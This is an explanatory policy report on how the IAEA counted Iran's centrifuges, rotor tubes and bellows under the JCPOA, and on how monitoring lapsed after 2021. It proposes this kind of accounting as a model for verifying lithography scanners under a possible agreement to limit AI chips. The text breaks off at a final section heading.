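# Counting centrifuge parts under the Iran nuclear deal as a model for tracking lithography machines

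## What are centrifuge rotors, bellows and lithography scanners, and what does it mean to account for them?

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a 2015 deal with six other states and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and inspection of those limits, in return for relief from sanctions. Nuclear inspectors spend most of their effort measuring uranium and plutonium. Under this deal the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, also kept count of gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and of the two centrifuge parts that are hardest to make, the rotor tubes and the bellows.

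An agreement to limit advanced AI could involve a similar task. The chips that train and run large AI models come from a small number of factories, and those factories depend on lithography scanners, very large machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. States that agreed to cap the output of AI chips might want a verified list of scanners, like the one the IAEA kept of centrifuges.

### The deal since 2015

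Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed the JCPOA's text in Vienna in July 2015, and the UN Security Council endorsed it that month in Resolution 2231. The limits and the sanctions relief took effect in January 2016. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to breach the limits about a year later. In August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered "snapback", a mechanism in Resolution 2231 that Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, likens to a reverse veto. The old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. The three governments hold that the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. An older UN ban on Iranian enrichment returned with them, according to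 the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia, China and Iran answer that the Europeans skipped the deal's own dispute procedure, so snapback was void and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. Iran's foreign ministry declared that day that the nuclear restrictions no longer bound the country (Iran Daily, *Iran announces JCPOA termination; blasts UN resolutions revival*, 2025). A US-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 ended more than three months of war and opened new talks, but it did not settle this dispute (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, 2026). That September, Russia and China ended the Council's mandate for independent monitoring of the sanctions, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The 2015 limits no longer operate on either legal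 view, because Iran is now under either a stricter UN regime or none.

### Gas centrifuges

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% U-235, and weapons-grade uranium usually means 90% or more. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. In uranium hexafluoride, the gas that plants use, a molecule with a U-238 atom is less than 1% heavier than one with a U-235 atom.

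A centrifuge exploits that difference by spinning the gas. The gas sits inside a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor tube, which turns at very high speed in a vacuum inside a fixed casing. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall a little more than the lighter ones, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in U-235. At equilibrium the ratio of U-235 to U-238 at the axis exceeds the ratio at the wall by a factor of

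exp(ΔM · v² / 2RT)

where ΔM is the difference in molar mass (0.003 kg per mole), v is the speed of the rotor wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature a wall speed of 350 metres per second gives a factor of about 1.08, and 500 metres per second gives about 1.16. A slow circulation of gas up and down the rotor multiplies this small effect along the tube's length, and scoops draw off an enriched stream at one end and a depleted stream at the other. One machine still achieves very little. Plants therefore pipe centrifuges together into cascades, in Iran typically of 164 or 174 machines, with each stage feeding the next.

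Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU) per year, where separative work is the effort needed to separate isotopes. Output rises with the rotor's length and steeply with its wall speed, so designers want long, fast rotors, but both length and speed cause engineering problems.

A centrifuge rotor's maximum speed depends on its material. The wall of a thin spinning tube bears a stress equal to its density times the square of its speed, so it can move no faster than √(strength/density). That limit is a little above 400 metres per second for a strong aluminium alloy and around 500 for maraging steel, a nickel-rich steel that becomes extremely strong after heat treatment. Carbon-fibre composites can go faster still because they are strong and light.

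A long, thin rotor tube has natural bending frequencies. When it spins at a rate that matches one of them, called a critical speed, a small imbalance can make the tube bow outwards and wreck the machine. A short rotor can stay below the first critical speed. Iran's experimental IR-2 and IR-3 machines, each with a single carbon-fibre tube, worked that way, and Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, note that such machines separate isotopes less effectively because they turn more slowly. A longer rotor has to pass through one or more critical speeds to reach full speed. It can do so with bellows, which are short flexible rings that join one rotor tube to the next and let the whole assembly bend slightly at those speeds. A bellows has to be thin enough to flex and strong enough to survive the same wall speeds as the tubes.

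The rest of the rotating assembly also allows almost no room for error. A magnetic bearing holds the top of the rotor in place without touching it, a pin or ball bearing carries the bottom with as little friction as possible, and every internal surface must resist a corrosive gas. A flaw in a rotor at full speed destroys the centrifuge. Casings and pipework are demanding too, but a flaw in a pipe only causes a leak.

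Two Iranian centrifuge models, the IR-1 and the IR-6, give a sense of scale. The IR-1 descends from a design that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole from the European enrichment company Urenco and later passed on to Iran. Iran developed the IR-6 much later. The figures below come from Voûte and Lincy's technical description and the capacity estimates in Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025).

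| | IR-1 | IR-6 |
|---|---|---|
| First tests with uranium gas | Late 1990s | 2013 |
| Height of machine | About 210 cm | 160–168 cm (estimate) |
| Width of casing | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| Rotor tubes | Aluminium alloy, 10.5 cm across and 40 cm long | Carbon fibre, probably two per machine |
| Bellows | Maraging steel | Carbon fibre in the original design; Iran has also made metal ones |
| Output per year | About 0.8 SWU | 6–10 SWU |

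The upper figure for the IR-6 comes from Iranian officials and is probably too high. They once claimed 2 to 3 SWU for the IR-1, which in practice delivers 0.8. Iran Watch says they may be using a unit based on the weight of the gas instead of the uranium in it, which would inflate the number by a factor of 1.47. Even at 6 SWU, one IR-6 does the work of seven or eight IR-1s.

The IAEA treats 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Producing that much at 90% enrichment from natural uranium, with 0.3% U-235 left in the waste, takes roughly 5,400 SWU. About 6,700 IR-1s or 900 IR-6s could do this in a year, so a plant using IR-6s can fit into a smaller building. Iran Watch's *Iran’s Centrifuges* (2023) estimated that a site twice as large as the ice surface of a professional hockey rink, full of IR-6s, could turn natural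 uranium into enough material for one weapon in two and a half months.

A secret plant of that size would be hard to find once it was running. That is one reason to track rotors and bellows from the workshop onwards, as the JCPOA's equipment clauses provided. Export controls alone could no longer limit Iran's supply of centrifuge parts. Between 1985 and 2002 Iran acquired about 2,000 centrifuge components and some sub-assemblies from abroad, but it then learned to make most of what it needed. In 2011 the United Nations listed "choke point" items that Iran could not yet produce. A decade later Voûte and Lincy judged that these were probably no longer choke points.

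### Lithography scanners

A scanner works like a precise projector. The pattern for one layer of a chip sits on a plate called a mask or reticle. The scanner lights the mask, shrinks the image and projects it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The mask and wafer move in step so that a narrow band of light scans across the pattern. The wafer then shifts, and the machine prints the next area. Other tools develop the coating, etch away material and lay down new films. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of such steps on dozens of different machines, and the wafer returns to a scanner for every layer that needs a new pattern.

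How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a simple relation:

smallest feature = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners use light of 193 nanometres. A film of water between the last lens and the wafer raises their numerical aperture to 1.35, and in practice they reach a resolution of about 38 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML, their only seller, gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for its standard EUV machines, which have a numerical aperture of 0.33, and 8 nanometres for the newest generation, which has a numerical aperture of 0.55.

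The short wavelength makes these machines difficult to build. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of the lenses in older machines. The light is also hard to produce. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a generator ejects 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, and a laser hits each droplet twice, first to shape it and then to vaporise it into a plasma that emits EUV. ASML spent more than €6 billion and 17 years on EUV research.

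Chipmakers use EUV only for the most intricate layers and print the rest with DUV, so a leading factory still needs both kinds of scanner. A factory without any EUV machine can also get below the 38-nanometre limit by multiple patterning, which splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns. The factory prints each pattern in a separate exposure or process cycle, and the lines interleave. This takes more scanner time, etching and deposition for each layer and creates more chances for the patterns to be misaligned, so the same equipment produces fewer good chips.

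Under American pressure, the Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV scanners to China since 2019, but it still allows sales of some DUV immersion machines. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts China's domestic output of AI chips in 2026 at only 1 to 2% of what US companies produce. It also describes how Huawei used networks of affiliated companies to obtain immersion scanners. A register of EUV machines alone would therefore miss the chips China already makes with immersion scanners.

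The case for tracking scanners rather than AI chips, which are small and come in enormous numbers, is that scanners are large, comparatively few and very expensive (an EUV machine can cost nearly $400 million), and no advanced chip can be made without them. IAPS calls access to chipmaking equipment the key variable in whether China can catch up in AI. Governments have so far used chipmakers' dependence on scanners by refusing to export the machines. Under an agreement, each party would declare the scanners it has and let inspectors check. A cap on scanners would then limit how many wafers a country could pattern in a year, roughly as a cap on centrifuges limits its separative work.

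### Terms of accounting

The IAEA developed its accounting methods for nuclear material. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines or uses most of the terms below, which apply to machines with little change.

Item accountancy is a way to verify a stock of separate objects by numbering, listing and counting them, and by reconciling every change with the list. The IAEA relies on it where nuclear material stays in identifiable units that nobody opens or alters, such as fuel assemblies at most reactors. If an inspector has a list of 500 numbered rotor tubes and finds 480 of them in a store and the other 20 in assembled centrifuges, all 500 are accounted for.

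Material accountancy does the same work for a substance. Gas, powder and liquid have no serial numbers, so inspectors measure quantities and strike a balance:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF is the "material unaccounted for", PB the stock at the beginning of the period, X what came in, Y what went out and PE the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and then measures 1,048 kg. The 2 kg unaccounted for may only be measurement error, since the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant closes its balance, or roughly 2 kg per tonne.

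The IAEA says that where an area holds only items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem to investigate. This is a large part of the appeal of counting machines, because measurement error cannot explain a missing rotor tube. However, the count can still miss a tube that was never listed.

Every count starts from a baseline, the verified inventory that inspectors check later changes against. If they verify 100 scanners in January, and the records then show six arrivals and one machine scrapped, they should find 105 in December.

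Inspectors cannot watch the machines in person all year, so they rely on containment and surveillance between visits. Containment means the walls, containers and other structures that prevent undetected access to an item, and seals show whether it has stayed intact. Surveillance means observation by people or recording devices. A locked room of spare centrifuges with a numbered seal on the door and a camera facing it has both. Some seals are simple loops of wire with unique markings, while others are battery-powered and log each opening. No seal can stop a determined thief. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to verify the contents again, although the break does not prove theft.

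These devices are meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken verified record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count. If the seal that an inspector fixed in March is intact in September, the March count of that room still holds. If the record is broken, inspectors can recount what is in the room, but that won't tell them what a workshop made and moved elsewhere in the meantime. Iran has kept the IAEA from monitoring centrifuge production since early 2021. In June 2024, France, Germany and the United Kingdom said in a declaration quoted by Iran Watch that the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were.

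## What did the Iran deal require for centrifuges and their parts?

The IAEA counted Iranian centrifuges under the deal's technical annex, *Annex I*, from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. Iran accepted limits or inspection at each stage of a centrifuge's life, from the tools that shape its rotor to the hall where it enriches uranium. The terms below run from 16 January 2016, when the limits took effect. The limits no longer operate, so the end dates are the ones written in the deal.

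| Layer | What Iran accepted | Paragraphs | Term | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production equipment | Declaration of all tools and locations, continuous monitoring | 80.2 | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Initial inventory, reports of changes, numbered count | 79, 80.1 | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Stored machines | Storage in one hall at Natanz, continuous monitoring | 29, 70 | 15 years | January 2031 |
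| Installed machines, Natanz | At most 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades | 27 | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Installed machines, Fordow | At most 1,044 IR-1s, no uranium | 45, 46 | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Undeclared sites | Access procedure with deadlines | 74–78 | 15 years | January 2031 |

Paragraph 80.2, which covers the tools, sets no time limit of its own. It is in the same section as paragraph 79, which sets 20 years for containment and surveillance of tubes and bellows, so *Inspections and Monitoring*, a guide to the deal's verification rules, also lists the tools under 20 years. The 15-year limit for access comes from the main text of the deal, which is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015).

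The cap on machines at Natanz was therefore due to end ten years before the count of their parts. Had the deal survived, Iran could have enlarged its enrichment plant from 2026, but inspectors would still have seen how fast it was making rotors. The deal also required Iran to complete the inventory of parts and declare its tools before it received sanctions relief, so the other states had a baseline by then.

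### The tools

Centrifuge makers shape metal rotor tubes on flow-forming machines. They fit a short, thick cylinder over a mandrel, a hard core that sets the tube's inner diameter. As the cylinder spins, rollers squeeze it along the mandrel into a longer, thinner tube. For carbon-fibre rotors, a filament-winding machine wraps resin-coated fibre around a mandrel, and the resin then hardens.

Under paragraph 80.2, Iran had to declare every flow-forming machine, filament-winding machine and mandrel that it used to make rotor tubes or bellows, and every location where it did this work. It also had to let the IAEA monitor the equipment continuously, to check that Iran made centrifuges only for activities the deal allowed. The mandrel, the smallest item on the list, may reveal the most about what the equipment was used to make, because a flow-forming machine can make many kinds of tube, while an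 ordinary mandrel fits only one diameter.

The flow-forming machines that make centrifuge rotors can also make missile parts. In the 1980s the German company H+H Metalform sold one to Brazil for rocket parts. When a co-owner visited the plant in 1987, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, he found the Brazilians trying to make centrifuge rotors on it. The machine worked very well for rockets, but the Brazilians could not hold the much finer tolerances that a rotor needs. Iraq bought a similar machine from H+H in December 1988, with an expanding mandrel and a trimming machine, for 6.3 million marks. It also asked H+H to supply about 50 finished steel rotors in the meantime, but the company could not make them to specification. So having a flow-forming machine does not prove that a factory can make working rotors, though a centrifuge programme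 may still be able to use a rocket factory's machine.

Paragraph 80.2 was weakest in covering only the equipment that Iran used for rotors and bellows. Iran's ballistic missile programme also had flow-forming and filament-winding machines. *Inspections and Monitoring* points out that Iran did not have to declare those machines or open them to inspection, and could have turned them to centrifuge work later. Iran could therefore have given the IAEA a truthful list of its rotor-making tools that left out much of its capacity to make rotors. The two industries were also closely linked. According to Henderson and Heinonen, in *Nuclear Iran: A Glossary of Terms*, Iran told the IAEA in 2004 that most of its centrifuge components came from workshops belonging to its defence industries.

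The deal separately controlled imports for ten years. A state that wanted to sell Iran nuclear equipment, or dual-use equipment for a nuclear or civilian purpose, had to submit the sale to a working group of the six powers and Iran. The group had up to 30 working days to decide. One member's objection could block a sale, because an appeal needed consensus in the Joint Commission, the body that oversaw the deal. The exporting state could also check how Iran used the dual-use goods. A new flow-forming machine bought openly for civilian work would therefore have left a record even if no centrifuge workshop declared it.

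### Rotor tubes and bellows

Paragraph 80.1, the clause closest to a register, required Iran to give the IAEA an initial inventory of every rotor tube and bellows it had and then report each change. The IAEA could verify the inventory by "item counting and numbering" and by containment and surveillance. The requirement covered loose parts as well as those inside old and new centrifuges.

Parts inside existing centrifuges are harder to count because inspectors cannot read a number on a tube spinning in a vacuum inside a casing. Inspectors can number new tubes before assembly and follow them into the machine. For existing machines, unless Iran takes them apart, inspectors have to count the casings and multiply by the number of parts in each, so they need to know the design. The EEAS text also required Iran and its partners to agree, before the deal took effect, on a template for describing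 each centrifuge type.

The best public figure for the IR-1 is four rotor tubes per machine. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, writes that the Pakistani machine it was based on "apparently" uses four segments, where the original Dutch design had six. Four 40-centimetre tubes total 160 centimetres, which fits the rotor length of 180 centimetres given by an Iranian official and leaves room for joints and end pieces. Four tubes have three joints between them, so an IR-1 should contain three bellows. The IR-2m has two tubes and one bellows, as Voûte and Lincy note. A cascade of 164 IR-2ms therefore holds 328 tubes, while the same number of IR-1s holds 656.

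The inventory left out bearings, motors, end caps and every other part. Paragraph 61 let Iran make centrifuge components only to meet needs that the annex recognised, but Iran did not have to list these other parts one by one. The inventory therefore covered only the parts without which the others are useless. The annex also treated the rotor as the central part elsewhere. It required Iran to disable one IR-1 cascade at its pilot plant by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipework.

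### Stored and installed machines

Before the deal, Iran had installed more than 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz and 2,710 at Fordow, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation. The deal let it keep 5,060 at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow. Those at Natanz could form at most 30 cascades, in their existing configurations and in the units already running. At Fordow, two of the six remaining cascades were to switch to making stable isotopes, which have medical and industrial uses, and the other four were to stand idle.

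Iran therefore had to remove more than 11,000 IR-1s and about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2ms and store them in Hall B of the Natanz plant. It also had to remove the pipework, valves, pressure sensors and frequency inverters (which drive the motors) that had served them, and later the cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps at Fordow. Under paragraph 70, the IAEA could monitor the store continuously for 15 years to verify that Iran took items out only to replace broken machines.

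Iran did not have to destroy any of this equipment, so it could have brought stored centrifuges back into use. Seals and cameras would have revealed this but could not have prevented it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) put Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, at 12 months or more under the initial limits if the IR-2ms stayed in storage. If Iran brought them back into use, the time fell to seven months.

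Iran could move a centrifuge from storage to the enrichment hall only as a one-for-one replacement for a failed or damaged machine of the same type. Without the same-type requirement, Iran could have replaced each failed IR-1 with an IR-6 and multiplied its output while staying within the limit of 5,060 machines. Paragraph 30 required the IAEA to confirm the failure before Iran removed the machine. Otherwise, an operator could have reported a working centrifuge as broken, taken a spare and kept the good rotor.

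Paragraph 62 required Iran to use its surplus IR-1s for repairs before building new ones. If the stock fell to 500 or below within the ten years, Iran could build more, but no faster than the average monthly rate at which machines crashed, and only up to a stock of 500. Iran had more than 11,000 in storage, which would have lasted about eleven years even if a fifth of its 5,060 working machines had failed every year. In effect, the clause banned new IR-1s for the decade, so any new IR-1 tube would have needed an explanation.

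The parties still argued over what production the deal allowed. Paragraph 61 permitted production "consistent" with Iran's enrichment plan, but neither the deal nor the plan defined the word. In August 2016, seven months in, the Institute for Science and International Security reported that Iran appeared to be making, or seeking to make, more components than its replacements justified. Inspectors could count the parts with a numbered inventory, but whether Iran needed them was a matter of interpretation, because the annex gave no formula for need except the one for spare IR-1s.

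From the end of year eight, January 2024, Iran could build up to 200 each of its newer IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges a year, but without rotors. After year ten, it could build complete machines at the same rate. It had to store the machines above ground at Natanz, under monitoring, until it needed them. For two years, Iran could have trained its workforce and tested its production lines on machines that could not enrich uranium. Completing the roughly 400 IR-6s built in that period would then have required about 800 rotor tubes, if each IR-6 has two, and inspectors could have looked for those tubes in their register.

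The limits for years 11 to 13 were in the enrichment plan, which the parties kept confidential until the Associated Press obtained it in 2016. The institute had also seen the plan and quoted sections of it. Iran was to install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, depending on their measured output. It could have 3,500 if each machine delivered 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each delivered 5 SWU or more. Between those points the number fell as output rose, which held the total near 12,500 SWU a year. But the number stayed at 2,500 above 5 SWU, so machines delivering 6 SWU each would have given a total of 15,000. Iran could have raised the total by making the rotors spin faster, and counting the machines would not have revealed the increase.

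### A worked ledger

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Natanz has 5,060 working IR-1s, each with four tubes and three bellows, and only 600 spares in Hall B. Ten machines fail every month, and Iran replaces each from the spares after inspectors confirm the failure. After ten months the stock is down to 500, so Iran may start building again at the crash rate of ten a month. By the end of the year, 120 machines have failed and Iran has made 20 new ones, using 80 new tubes and 60 new bellows.

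| | Machines in January | Machines in December | Tubes in December | Bellows in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 5,060 | 5,060 | 20,240 | 15,180 |
| Spare | 600 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Confirmed failures | 0 | 120 | 480 | 360 |
| Total | 5,660 | 5,680 | 22,720 | 17,040 |

Adding the 80 new tubes to the January total of 22,640 gives 22,720, so the account balances. The number of installed machines has not changed all year, so an inspector who looked only at the enrichment hall would have missed both the 120 failures and the 80 new tubes.

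If the inspectors then find only 440 tubes among the scrap, 40 are missing, enough for ten IR-1s. The shortfall may be innocent, because a rotor that breaks at full speed can leave fragments that are hard to count. Or Iran may have kept sound tubes from machines that failed for another reason, such as a bad bearing. The annex required the IAEA to confirm that a machine had failed, but did not say how Iran should store, mark or destroy the broken rotor. A tighter text would have required Iran to keep the remains until inspectors had matched them to the numbers on the list.

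Ten IR-1s alone would pose no threat. Iran would need about 6,700 of them to make enough enriched uranium for one weapon from natural uranium in a year, and those machines would hold about 26,800 tubes, more than the whole ledger contains. It could do the same with 900 IR-6s, which would hold about 1,800 tubes if each has two. It would need even fewer if it started from uranium it had already enriched. The institute's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) calculated that 650 IR-6s, or about 1,300 tubes, could produce enough for one weapon in about a month from the stocks Iran had that November. The register therefore had to separate tubes by model, because a number of missing tubes that would hardly matter for the IR-1 could be serious for the IR-6.

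### Sites that Iran had not declared

A tube made in a secret workshop would never be entered in this ledger, so checking the ledger for missing tubes would not reveal it. The deal set out a procedure, with deadlines, for seeking access to such places. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work, or any activity inconsistent with the deal, it had to tell Iran why and ask for an explanation. If the explanation did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing. Iran could propose another way to settle the matter. If the two sides had not resolved it within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to do it.

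The commission had eight members: Iran, the six powers and the EU. Five votes were enough, so the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU could together overrule Iran, Russia and China. Military sites were not exempt, although requests could not aim at interfering with Iran's military activities. The deadlines add up to 24 days, but the process would have taken longer because the first exchange of questions and answers had no time limit.

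Whether 24 days is too long depends on what inspectors are looking for. Uranium leaves particles that are very hard to clean away. In 2003 Iran had more than six months to sanitise the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge research site, and samples still revealed enriched uranium. At Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran where other governments suspected work on centrifuges and weapons, Iran bulldozed the buildings and laid out a garden and a playground before inspectors came in 2004. The inspectors found no trace of nuclear activity. *Inspections and Monitoring* describes both cases and predicts that the 24-day procedure will work well against a secret enrichment plant but poorly against small-scale work without nuclear material.

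A rotor workshop is more like Lavisan-Shian than Kalaye, because it can shape tubes for years without any uranium on site and its main tools can be moved. The flow-forming machine that H+H sold to Iraq went by truck through Turkey. The access procedure was therefore least useful for the items the deal counted most carefully. The procedure was also due to expire in 2031, five years before the surveillance of tubes and bellows. After 2031, the IAEA would have had to rely on intelligence from its member states and on its ordinary rights of access, which have no deadline for settling a dispute.

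### What was new

Those ordinary rights come mainly from the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have with the IAEA on top of their basic safeguards. Under the protocol a state declares the location and scale of its facilities for making enrichment equipment, as well as its exports and imports of certain goods. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on a nuclear site. The IAEA would learn that a workshop makes centrifuge parts and roughly how much work it does. The JCPOA added a numbered list of the parts and continuous monitoring of the machines that make them, which the protocol does not provide.

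Iran had accepted some control over centrifuge parts before the JCPOA. In 2003 it agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment, and in November 2004 it extended the suspension to the manufacture and import of centrifuges and their components. Inspectors sealed parts and some manufacturing equipment, and Iran removed the seals in January 2006. Such a freeze is fairly easy to verify, because inspectors can question any new tube or broken seal. Under the JCPOA, centrifuges still failed and spares were still moved, so inspectors had to keep track of permitted changes. The interim deal of November 2013 was a step towards this because it gave the IAEA access to rotor workshops, as Henderson and Heinonen record, about two years before the numbered inventory.

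Iraq is the nearest precedent for monitoring machine tools. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN and IAEA inspectors destroyed much of the equipment, tagged dual-use machine tools that Iraq could keep for civilian work, and installed cameras at some sites. This work continued until the inspectors left in December 1998. The Council had imposed the system on a defeated state, and Iraq had far less say over access than Iran later negotiated.

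Even so, tags help inspectors track only the machines they have already found, and the inspectors in Iraq missed things. Rashdiya, north of Baghdad, was the main research site of the Iraqi centrifuge programme. After the war, Iraq dismantled the test pits there and scattered unrelated equipment around the building to disguise its purpose. According to exportcontrols.info, inspectors grasped the site's full importance only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had defected and Iraq decided to reveal more.

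The JCPOA combined these methods in one system that put production tools, parts, spares and working machines under inspection at the same time. Both the deal and the Security Council's resolution state that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state or for international law.

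## How did the monitoring work, and what was lost when access ended?

For about five years, the IAEA could track Iran's centrifuge rotor tubes from the machines that shaped them to the cascades that used them. Iran began withholding recordings from the monitoring cameras in February 2021 and removed the cameras in June 2022. The agency now says it will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made.

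### Inspection from 2016 to early 2021

The IAEA reported to its Board of Governors every quarter. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2017) states that by November 2017 Iran had declared its production and stock of rotor tubes and bellows and had let inspectors verify the items. Every declared tube, bellows and finished rotor was under continuous monitoring, including those Iran had made since the deal took effect. Inspectors had also confirmed that Iran was using its declared production equipment only for centrifuges the deal allowed.

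Some of the monitoring equipment stored its recordings on media inside Iran, under IAEA seal, until inspectors came to service it and swap the media, so "continuous" monitoring did not mean that staff in Vienna were watching live pictures. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the agency's standard practice allows at most three months between such visits. Electronic seals provided information sooner because they transmitted their status to inspectors on the nuclear site.

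In January 2017 the agency confirmed that Iran had moved its surplus centrifuges and pipework from Fordow to the store at Natanz as planned, according to Press TV (2017), an Iranian state broadcaster. In the quarter before the November 2017 report, Iran took 16 IR-1s out of storage to replace damaged or failed ones, or about five a month for a plant of 5,060 machines. At that rate the store's 11,000 or so spares would have lasted more than a century, and Iran had built no new IR-1s.

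At Fordow, inspectors found 1,034 IR-1 centrifuges in the six cascades, ten fewer than the permitted 1,044. Iran had removed ten machines, modified them and set them up separately for research on stable isotopes, which accounted for the difference. The IAEA put the cost of verifying the whole deal, including inspections under the Additional Protocol, at €9.2 million a year.

Inspectors also sampled and tested the carbon fibre that Iran used for rotor tubes, and in November 2017 all of it was under containment and surveillance. This gave them a second way to check the count, because they could calculate the most tubes Iran could make from its fibre, even if they had missed a winding machine. Iran later wound tubes from fibre that the agency had not kept under continuous surveillance. Inspectors still counted tubes from the declared machines, but they could no longer use the fibre to set a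 reliable upper limit.

The number of rotors for advanced centrifuges was another point of friction, because the deal gave no formula for how many Iran needed. According to the Associated Press story *UN nuclear report notes Iran is making sensitive parts*, published by Oneindia, the agency said in a confidential report that it wanted to track how many rotor tubes Iran was making and for which models. Its technical discussions with Iran were continuing. The worry was that Iran could build up a large stock of advanced rotors in the name of research and install them quickly later. But inspectors monitored each declared rotor, so they would at least have known the size of that stock.

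The public did not know the count of centrifuge parts. The Institute for Science and International Security (2017) called the International Atomic Energy Agency's reports "deficient" in what they disclosed about verification. The complaint is fair for centrifuge parts. The agency's November 2017 report divides Iran's 96.7 kg of enriched uranium into five forms, including 0.3 kg left in the process lines, but gives no figure for rotor tubes or bellows. The institute also objected to the agency's reporting on Section T, the part of the deal that bans work useful for designing a nuclear explosive. The agency repeatedly said it was verifying Section T, while its director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that it needed more guidance on how to do so.

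In March 2018 Amano told the Board that inspectors had been able to visit every site they needed to, and he called the deal "a significant gain for verification", according to Iran Watch's *Iran is Implementing Nuclear-related JCPOA Commitments, Director General Amano Tells IAEA Board* (2018). An inspected state has a reason to keep the figures confidential, since its enemies could use a table of rotors by model to work out how fast its programme was growing. But the secrecy left outside analysts with no official public figure for the tubes Iran held when the monitoring stopped, so they have to start their estimates from a guess.

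Monitoring continued after Iran stopped observing the deal's limits. From May 2019 Iran dropped its commitments one by one, citing its rights under the deal's text. In January 2020 it announced that its programme was no longer under any operational restriction, but that it would cooperate with the agency "as in the past". For the next year inspectors had almost full access while Iran openly broke the limits. They reported that Iran had been enriching uranium to 5% since July 2019 and to 20% since January 2021.

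### Iran keeps the recordings

A law passed by Iran's parliament then required the government to stop all inspections beyond those in the basic safeguards agreement. On 11 February 2021 Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, warned Iran that the agency might be unable to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work. On 15 February Iran gave notice that it would end its "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February. These measures included the Additional Protocol and the monitoring of centrifuge component manufacturing.

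On 21 February, Iran and the agency agreed that the agency's equipment would keep recording for up to three months. The data would stay in Iran, so that the agency could fill the gap later if the parties revived the deal. In May they extended the arrangement by a month. When the extension ran out on 24 June, Iran did not reply to letters asking whether the arrangement still held, though Iranian officials indicated informally that the equipment was still running. At that point the agency could still recover all the data if the recordings survived and Iran handed them over.

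On 23 June 2021 an attack, which the IAEA calls an "incident", hit the workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows. Iran took down the agency's four cameras there and didn't let inspectors see them until 4 September, after two written requests. One camera was in pieces, another was severely damaged, and the other two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and put them under seal without examining them. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the remains that Iran showed inspectors. The agency asked Iran to find the missing parts and explain their absence.

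The attack on Karaj halted production there for a time and damaged the only independent record of what the workshop had produced. The agency had asked Iran to let it reinstall cameras before production resumed, but by early September it had not been able to reinstall any. Its three-month limit for servicing equipment elsewhere in Iran had also passed in late August. Grossi reported that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge, already declining, had fallen significantly further.

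Iran moved the production of tubes and bellows to Isfahan in January 2022 and to Natanz in April. A transfer like this is awkward for inspectors even with cameras at both ends, because they have to confirm that every listed tool leaves the old site, arrives at the new one and isn't used in between. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows at that point, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

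### New centrifuges at Fordow and Natanz

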